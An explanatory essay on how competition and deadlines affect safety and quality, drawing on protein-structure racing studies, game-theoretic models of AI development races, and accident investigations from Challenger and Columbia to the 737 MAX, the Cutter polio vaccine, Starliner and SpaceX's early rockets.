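Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so their designers need to know its shape. Structural biologists usually find the shape by growing crystals of the protein, exposing them to X-rays and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposit the finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, and measured the parts of their model as follows:

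- For potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite the structure within three years, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.
- They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.
- They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit. This omits the growing of crystals, which can take longest.
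- For quality, they combined three technical scores: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for checking, and the share of implausible bond angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 10 per cent of the high-potential structures were in a race, compared with about 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Structures typically took 1.8 years to finish, and scientists finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which would put the average one below about three-quarters of the low-potential structures.

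Adjusting for the size of the protein, a strong predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 per cent, which suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained between projects led by the same person, so careless scientists being drawn to fashionable proteins does not fully explain it either. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

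The best check uses scientists who had less to gain from being first. Publicly funded "structural genomics" groups set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and published about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. For proteins of low potential, the two groups produced work of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but more steeply among the scientists competing for publication. If the decline in the public groups reflects harder proteins, competition explains the additional decline among the other scientists, which amounts to 0.4 standard deviations of quality and over four months less work. This assumes that promising proteins were equally harder for both groups. If the public groups chose the easier promising proteins, the comparison exaggerates the effect of competition.

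The public groups also finished over a year sooner on average, without producing worse structures. Much of the difference in speed is probably because they seldom wrote a paper and their proteins were somewhat simpler, but their example shows that a short project isn't necessarily rushed.

The results for structures that were actually in a race fit the theory less well. These structures were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a gap well within the range of chance. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of the threat of competition, because a scientist may rush for fear of a rival who doesn't exist. They therefore used human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses, to estimate the effect of the threat. By this method, a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race shortens the work by two months and lowers quality by 0.2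 standard deviations.

The simple estimate is about 12 times smaller than the adjusted one for speed and about 400 times smaller for quality. A poor measure of the threat can't fully explain this, because it should shrink both estimates by the same factor. Stronger teams may enter more races, which would hide a loss of quality, or human proteins may be difficult in ways that their size doesn't reveal. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it does so.

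Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those randomly told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. The group expecting a rival also planned about 3 per cent fewer quality checks, and the drop was 5 to 10 per cent for repeating key experiments or running extra ones. Most of the other fields surveyed gave similar results. Only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted replied, and people may not like to admit they would skip checks. Even so, the answers suggest that much of the time saved does not come from dropping whole checks.

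### Paying for the same structure twice

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but drug design usually needs a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a lower figure means finer detail). About 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the public groups do not meet that standard.

Improving a published structure is slow because it usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful scientist takes a year to reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, while a hurried one publishes at 3.0 after six months. Someone else then needs another year to reach 2.5. Biologists who need only the rough shape get it six months sooner, but drug designers, who need the finer structure, wait at least six months longer. In the archive, the average wait for an improved version was 3.1 years.

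Later versions did recover about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. To estimate what this cost, Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the price of producing one:

- low estimate: 18,963 structures × $80,000 = $1.5 billion
- high estimate: 54,816 structures × $160,000 = $8.8 billion

These totals cover the period since the archive opened in 1971. The high estimate includes every repeat, even those that improved nothing. The low estimate includes only repeats that Hill and Stein class as a full improvement, but it attributes all of them to the race. Some scientists would surely have returned to old proteins anyway once they had better equipment. Neither figure adds the cost to drug developers of waiting three years or subtracts the value of having a rough structure sooner, so Hill and Stein do not conclude that science has too much competition.

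### What losing costs, and what scientists think it costs

How much scientists should hurry depends on the penalty for coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this penalty in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, both teams had deposited their structures before either became public, so the losers had little chance to change their work in response. Experience and prestige were poor predictors of who won, although the winners were not random.

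The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than it would have if it had won, but still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total, which is far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect.

| | Scientists' estimate | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
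| Citations lost by being beaten | 59% | 21% |

Scientists who submit a paper estimate a 27 per cent chance that a rival will publish first and a 59 per cent loss of citations if that happens, which gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent. The record suggests a 3 per cent chance and a 21 per cent loss, which gives an expected loss of about 0.6 per cent, roughly 25 times smaller.

Beliefs like these can affect when a scientist publishes. Suppose a scientist has one evenly matched rival, and a month's delay lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent. If credit is measured in citations, that delay lowers expected credit by 1.2 per cent under the actual penalty for losing, and by 4.2 per cent under the penalty scientists typically believe they face. If another month would improve the work by 3 per cent, a scientist who knew the actual penalty would keep working, while one with typical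 beliefs would publish.

The fear is less exaggerated than the table implies, because losing also affects careers. Beaten scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34 per cent fewer. A rival can publish before a team has finished, and teams beaten at that stage took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures than teams beaten after depositing. The 3 per cent figure is for scientists who were mostly hurrying already, and anyone who slowed down alone would face a higher risk. However, scientists' answers were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared them with the races most like the one the scientists had been asked to imagine.

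Scientists can therefore perceive more pressure than they are really under, and the perceived pressure makes them rush. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they still consider a paper after a rival publishes first. This should reduce the real penalty, but it can't reduce haste unless scientists know about it. Publicising the true odds might help even if the rewards stayed the same.

### When the winner's risk falls on everyone

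Researchers who lose a race to publish on a protein lose some citations. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI, where being first matters far more because the AI would be so powerful, and where the winner can cause a disaster for everyone.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

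A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

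(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ ÷ (e × n) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (e × n).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team gains anything from this, because both give up the same amount of safety and each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions.

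Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level below s − Δ, when letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to it. The leader therefore needs to cut only until overtaking isn't worthwhile, which gives

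s = Δ ÷ e

again with a maximum of 1. When the top two are almost level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

The table gives the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from these formulas with μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
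| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, as does a larger μ, which makes skill count for more than risk-taking. More teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

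Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a weak team then has no special reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has no special reason to cut precautions. For two teams with e = 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 56 per cent when each team learns only its own capability.

The size of these risks depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured. *Windfall clause* proposals, under which AI firms would share very large profits, use the same model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model's disaster is existential and destroys all the value of the AI. A team with e = 1 therefore considers losing to a competitor as bad as a catastrophe for humanity. Few people would agree with that on reflection, though a firm that counted only its own profits might come close.

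### Rivals who can respond

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. The paper was prompted by AI company leaders' calls for "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their speed between zero and full, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

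The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The same is true in Austin's game between software developers when most deadlines are impossible.

An example shows what "low" means. Suppose that the firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, that safety research advances at half of full speed, and that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Keeping pace with safety then gives 5 per cent growth. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, but the yearly risk of losing everything counts against it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms do better by racing if

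yearly risk < (1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5%

A risk of disaster just below 5 per cent a year adds up to nearly 40 per cent over ten years. Two firms that cared only about profit would accept that risk, and neither would want an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered the losses to everyone else.

In this model, the earlier advice to keep capabilities secret holds only if rivals have no chance to react. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-off race, a leader who knows a rival is close is tempted to cut precautions. When firms can respond, knowing each other's progress lets them detect a broken agreement and speed up in turn, which discourages cheating. If firms can hide their progress for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

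The result on the number of teams has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

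Experiments on such races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. An unsafe move brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

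Neither of the main preregistered predictions held up. Participants chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analyses, participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both patterns are plausible, and the first has stronger support, but both need to be tested in a new experiment. Participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their gamble endangers others.

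### Races with and without a second chance

The protein studies support one premise of the AI models, that skilled people cut their work short when they expect a rival. They do this even though second place still gets 44 per cent of the citations, and Hill and Stein's model implies that they would hurry more if second place got none. But a loss of 0.4 standard deviations in the quality of a protein structure can't be converted into a probability of disaster. It measures how a group of scientists responded to one set of rewards, in a field where more time reliably improves the result.

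The larger difference is whether a mistake can be corrected. Anyone with about $120,000 and enough time can redo a poor protein structure, so the harm from racing is mostly lost money and delay. A rough early version may even be worth having. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI either works or causes a disaster, and nobody gets another attempt. The model leaves out rework, which determines whether haste saves time in most other projects. It therefore suits irreversible catastrophes but fits poorly where a developer can withdraw a faulty system and try again.

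A team's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a disaster harms only the teams that took risks, so precautions protect a careful team's benefits when a reckless rival fails. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team that loses the race has no such protection, which weakens its reason to be careful.

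Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing without slowing the early search. According to Hill and Stein, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Rivals could still compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain stage where a second team made success more likely, and the first team to succeed then had time to work carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. AI developers who wanted a similar arrangement would have to agree on the milestone at which rivals should hold back, and be able to tell when a rival had reached it.

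## What accident investigations found about schedules

Studies of protein structures, patents and software projects compare many cases but reveal little about any one of them. Accident investigators may spend months on a single case, questioning witnesses under oath, reading internal emails and examining the wreckage. This sometimes allows them to trace a deadline's effects from the decision to set it to the part that failed.

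### Challenger and the flight rate

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the schedule pressure to NASA's promise of routine, economical spaceflight. NASA aimed for 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained its staff, and scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract employees were working 72 hours a week. Technicians had taken 45 parts from other Shuttles for Challenger, and later crews were about to run short of training time.

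These shortages did not cause the joint to fail. The commission's clearest link between the flight rate and the O-rings is that NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that Shuttle's boosters and found fresh O-ring erosion, too late to be considered in the review. But one more report of erosion might have changed little. In July 1985, NASA had put a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived it for six flights in a row.

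The forecast for the morning of Challenger's launch was well below freezing. On a call with NASA the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A cold O-ring is harder and slower to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and about half an hour later the company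 recommended launching.

Mulloy's question is weaker evidence than it seems that the schedule decided the matter. He testified that he was objecting to a new temperature limit, proposed on the eve of launch after 24 flights without one. He also doubted that anyone at Thiokol's plant in Utah had heard him. The Thiokol manager who made the remark about hats said that comments like Mulloy's had made little difference to him. Boisjoly, however, felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. That motive was commercial, though the customer wanted to launch on time.

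The commission also blamed poor communication. The officials responsible for the final decision did not know that Thiokol had objected, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), which drew on the same evidence, concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and that Congress had helped create the pressure. But it considered the fundamental problem to be several years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. Managers at every level had received information about the joint, yet nobody suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month plan to fix the fault. The two inquiries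 agree on most of the facts but disagree about which cause mattered most, and we can't measure that from a single accident.

### Columbia and a date in 2004

On 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devotes a section to NASA's plan to launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, more than a year after Columbia's launch. The station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to prove to the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. By all accounts, the date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. Technical problems then grounded the Shuttles in the summer of 2002 and other delays accumulated, but the date stayed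 the same. NASA now had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months, and its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day.

To save time, managers reduced some tests, ran more tasks in parallel, scheduled work over the winter holidays and arranged for a third shift. By December 2002 they had used up all the slack in the schedule and still expected to be one or two months late. NASA was therefore accepting more risk to meet a date it would probably miss.

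In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the tank's bipod ramp, near the struts that attach the Shuttle to the tank, and hit one of the boosters. Managers had classified all the earlier foam losses they knew of from this area as "in-flight anomalies". This time they chose a less serious category and set the deadline for addressing the problem after the next launch. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight as well. Stopping to fix the foam would have delayed Node 2, and the next Shuttle also had to collect a station crew who were close to their 180-day limit in space.

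Foam from the same area struck Columbia 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked mostly about the implications for the following flight. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers withdrew a request to the Defense Department for them and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need". That meant showing that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers could not do without pictures. In 1986, Thiokol's engineers had similarly had to prove that a launch was unsafe, instead of NASA having to prove that it was safe.

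The board concluded only that the 2004 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. This seems about right. Debris had hit the Shuttle on every flight since 1981, although the design did not allow for it. The date may help explain why managers did not stop to fix the foam after October 2002, but not why they had tolerated it for two decades before.

Budget pressure had affected the Shuttle programme for longer. The programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and NASA had cut safety staff and more than half of the mandatory inspection points. The board also blamed a hierarchy in which engineers' concerns rarely reached senior managers.

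### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a sign of trouble because nothing terrible has followed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the idea to explain both Shuttle accidents. The O-rings were not supposed to erode. When one did, engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. That decision set a precedent, so the next case of erosion no longer alarmed them. Somewhat worse damage then extended what they considered normal. NASA treated foam loss in the same way, and used the reassuring term "in-family" for problems it had seen before.

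Surviving a hazard several times is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before Columbia's last flight, six Shuttle flights are known to have lost foam from the bipod ramp, and all six returned safely. If each loss had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the Shuttle, there would still be a 53 per cent chance of all six returning. Nobody noticed two of the losses until the accident board had NASA re-examine old photographs.

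In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA's managers followed the agency's usual procedures and sincerely regarded the joint as an acceptable risk, because one review after another had accepted it. She rejects the view, widely held after the accident, that they knew the launch was dangerous and gambled to keep to the schedule. In her account, schedules and budgets mattered because they shaped what people saw as normal over several years, not because managers consciously traded away safety on the night before launch.

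The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a similar view. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, had compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The board objected that a player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers did not see the risk that way. The best evidence for this is that they stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts that they considered dangerous. Managers who always put the schedule first would have flown with those too. However, the board had invited Vaughan to testify, so its agreement does not independently confirm her theory.

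Her account is more persuasive about the years before Challenger than about the evening before the launch. That evening, engineers who knew the joint well warned that the cold was outside all previous experience with it. Managers may have believed the engineers were wrong, but by then they could not have missed the warning.

Feynman gave the schedule a larger role. He argued that if engineers can't meet the original safety criteria in time for scheduled launches, people alter the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". His account is compatible with Vaughan's theory and explains how a schedule can lower standards without anyone deciding to lower them.

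The difference matters for prevention. In Austin's model of software teams, developers know when they take a shortcut, so a manager can reduce shortcuts by making it less damaging to admit a delay. But someone who has come to see a fault as normal doesn't think there is anything to admit, so it may help more to give the decision to people outside the project who still apply the original standard. The board recommended this for NASA, proposing an independent authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any waivers.

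### The 737 MAX and its competitor

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with the A320neo, a new fuel-efficient version of Airbus's most popular airliner. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) wrote the main congressional report on the crashes.

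In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a sensor, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Yet one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots about this result.

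The committee's account starts with the competition. The summary reproduced in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes extensive efforts to cut costs, maintain the programme's schedule and avoid slowing the production line. In one example from the report, according to the aviation site AirInsight, Boeing reduced the hours set aside for testing cockpit systems. This is the most direct link between the schedule and the design, but the cut also saved money. The committee groups cost, schedule and production rate together as "production pressures", so it is hard to say how much the schedule contributed.

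Some of the motives had little to do with the schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* lists "Level B" pilot training as a design objective for the MAX. Pilots of the previous 737 could then switch to it without simulator training, which saves airlines money. That gave Boeing a reason to play down new features such as MCAS, however much time it had to develop the aircraft.

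The worries about production and schedule pressure that AirInsight mentions date from 2018, after the aircraft had entered service. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee about "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff. Rushed production can cause faults in individual aircraft, but it can't explain a flaw in software that Boeing had designed earlier and installed throughout the fleet. Production pressure might, however, have made Boeing more reluctant to stop deliveries after the first crash.

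Weak oversight let the flaw through. According to *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (Axios, 2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and some Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA failed to alert it to potential problems. Plane & Pilot notes that almost all manufacturers certify some of their own work this way, so the practice alone doesn't explain why this aircraft failed. The committee called the crashes the "horrific culmination" of a series of failures (quoted in Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). It did not claim to have found one decisive cause.

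### A vaccine licensed in a day

The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the same day scientists declared it safe. DocsTeach's *Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* describes what followed. By 25 April there were reports of polio in vaccinated children, and on 27 April Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, recalled its vaccine. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the virus with formaldehyde, but some of Cutter's doses contained live virus.

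According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, the official verdict faulted both Cutter's vaccine and the US Public Health Service's safety tests, which the service then drastically revised. The vaccine had been licensed in one day. A longer review would have helped only if officials had used the time to improve those tests, because repeating an inadequate test for another month might have missed the virus again.

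This case also has a rough comparison group. The government had approved six manufacturers, but investigators traced the defective doses largely to Cutter. Even there, 11 of the 17 lots produced no more polio cases than expected, while the other six produced abnormally many. Haste in licensing can't account for this difference, because it applied to good and bad lots alike, but it may explain why nobody caught the bad ones.

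Speed probably did more harm by increasing the number of children exposed. About 401,000 received Cutter's vaccine in the two weeks before the recall. Polio usually takes a week or more to cause paralysis, so most of the children were vaccinated before doctors could have seen a pattern of cases. A gradual release, with a pause after the first doses from each lot, would have limited the damage, but it would also have left other children unprotected as the summer polio season approached.

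The Public Health Service counted 79 polio cases among vaccinated children and 90 among their contacts. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, later attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine. About ten people died. According to a later account, also called *The Cutter Incident*, a court made Cutter pay compensation without finding it negligent, and the disaster led to effective federal regulation of vaccines.

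### Starliner, always close to launch

Boeing's Starliner capsule left for the space station on its first crewed flight on 5 June 2024, carrying two astronauts on a test planned to last eight to 14 days. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA brought it back empty, and the astronauts returned safely months later in a SpaceX capsule. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and now classifies the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*.

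The Starliner investigators describe schedule pressure from a launch date that kept moving, unlike Columbia's fixed date. In a passage quoted by SpaceQ, they write that "persistent proximity to launch over several years" created stress and fatigue, damaged trust and restricted the work engineers could do to reduce risks. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

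A project can therefore be years late and still be rushed throughout. Suppose engineers need six months for a thorough series of tests, but the launch is never more than two months away. Even after three years of delays, the schedule will never have had room for those tests. Van Oorschot's simulated software team, which never recovered between monthly deadlines, had a similar problem. One long postponement may be safer than many short ones that add up to the same delay.

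Schedule is only one of the causes in the report. SpaceQ lists inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, poorly supervised subcontractors, and a hands-off contract that gave NASA little insight into the capsule's development. According to Aerospace America, NASA's desire to have two companies that could carry crews to the station also sometimes overrode technical concerns. That goal would have created pressure to approve Starliner regardless of the schedule. When NASA published the report, engineers had not found the root cause of the thruster failures. The investigators could show that people were tired and short of time, but not that this had made the thrusters fail.

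### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board heard from an expert on hindsight bias and tried to reconstruct each foam decision as it had appeared to the people making it. It noted that flights with foam damage alternated with flights that went well, so engineers saw mixed evidence. The Board also relied on documents from before the accident, which hindsight could not have influenced. Among these were NASA's charts from December 2002, which show that the schedule had no slack left. Interviews are less reliable. A worker who recalls feeling uneasy about the pace in 2002 may be remembering correctly, or may feel more certain because seven people died.

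A stronger safeguard is to write down the criticism before anyone knows the outcome. In observations published by SpaceRef, some reviewers of NASA's recovery from Columbia acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight about NASA's decisions since the accident, but say they wrote all their comments before the next Shuttle flew. On that flight, in July 2005, the tank lost another large piece of foam, which missed the Shuttle.

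These findings are subject to selection bias because investigators study projects that went wrong. The Challenger commission's report does include a rushed project that ended well. In 1984, NASA took at most ten months to conceive, design and fly a mission to retrieve two stranded satellites. The commission called the mission a resounding success, but cited it as an example of the demands that wore down NASA's resources.

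Comparing all Shuttle flights would be fairer, but there were only two losses in the first 113 missions. If half of the missions were rushed and rushing made no difference, both losses would still fall in the rushed half about a quarter of the time. Researchers would do better to count more frequent events, such as waivers or damaged parts, and compare them with the slack in the schedule before each flight.

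The Challenger commission made a comparison of this kind for temperature. The evening before the launch, someone had answered Thiokol's engineers by pointing out that hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Among the flights with O-ring damage, temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. The pattern had been hard to see because people were looking only at the flights with problems, which is also how accident investigators usually look at schedules.

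The Columbia board compared NASA with organisations that had better safety records. Its most relevant example is the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and, according to the board, is free from schedule and cost pressure. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. This fits the idea that safety improves when the people who approve a launch have no stake in its date. However, the figures come from a briefing at the Aerospace Corporation's own forum, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in age and design. The board also chose its examples because they were successful, so it could not tell how many equally independent safety bodies had failed.

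## Rocket programmes that test early and fail often

The Challenger and Columbia investigators studied unplanned losses, whereas rocket engineers who practise iterative testing plan for losses and fly their early versions with nobody aboard. They argue that this is quicker than years of analysis, even allowing for the time lost to explosions.

### What a flight can reveal

Engineers can calculate the loads on a rocket and fire its engines on the ground, but they cannot reproduce a whole flight. Some faults appear only in flight, when the air thins, propellant sloshes in the tanks, stages separate and the structure vibrates without a test stand holding it down.

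SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, had one of these faults. On its third launch, in August 2008, the first stage separated and then ran into the back of the second. The first stage's new engine had kept producing a little thrust after shutdown. Ground tests had not shown this thrust because the pressure in the engine's chamber was below the air pressure at sea level, but near the edge of space the thrust was enough to push the empty stage forward. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next Falcon 1 reached orbit eight weeks after the failure.

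Most failures are harder to explain. The rocket normally transmits measurements until it breaks up, and engineers list the faults that could have produced those measurements. They rule out as many as they can, try to reproduce the rest on a test stand, then change the part and test the new one. Reproducing the fault matters because several explanations often fit the same data, and fixing the wrong fault leaves the rocket as dangerous as before.

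Whether to fly early depends heavily on how long a failure holds up the project. Suppose a team could fly now with a 60 per cent chance of failure, or spend another 12 months on analysis and ground tests to reduce the chance to 20 per cent. A failure costs L months of investigation, repairs and rebuilding, after which the next flight succeeds. Flying now is quicker on average if

(0.6 − 0.2) × L < 12, or L < 30 months

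A failed test might delay a programme by three months if its factory has almost finished the next rocket, but the delay could exceed 30 months if the team's only rocket took years to build.

A Starship test flight also costs much less than a launch of the Space Launch System, NASA's own Moon rocket. George Scott, of the NASA inspector general's office, told Congress that each of the system's first four launches would cost at least $4.2 billion, including the capsule and ground systems. SpaceX spent $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Divided among that year's five flights, this is $600 million each, one-seventh as much. That figure overstates the cost of losing a Starship because the money also paid for design work and ground tests.

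### From Falcon 1 to Falcon 9

Falcon 1 failed on its first three launches. In 2006 a fuel leak caused a fire seconds after liftoff, in 2007 sloshing propellant sent the second stage into a roll, and in 2008 the two stages collided after separating. Each failure had a different cause, as one would hope if engineers were removing a fault each time. But SpaceX was nearly out of money, and Foust (2026) writes in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that a fourth failure could have ended the company.

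If it had done so, few people would now cite SpaceX as evidence for failing early. Astra, another American company that openly accepted failures, reached orbit twice in seven attempts with its Rocket 3 and retired it in 2022. Admiring histories of SpaceX leave out the firms that failed early and then closed, so they have the same selection problem as accident reports.

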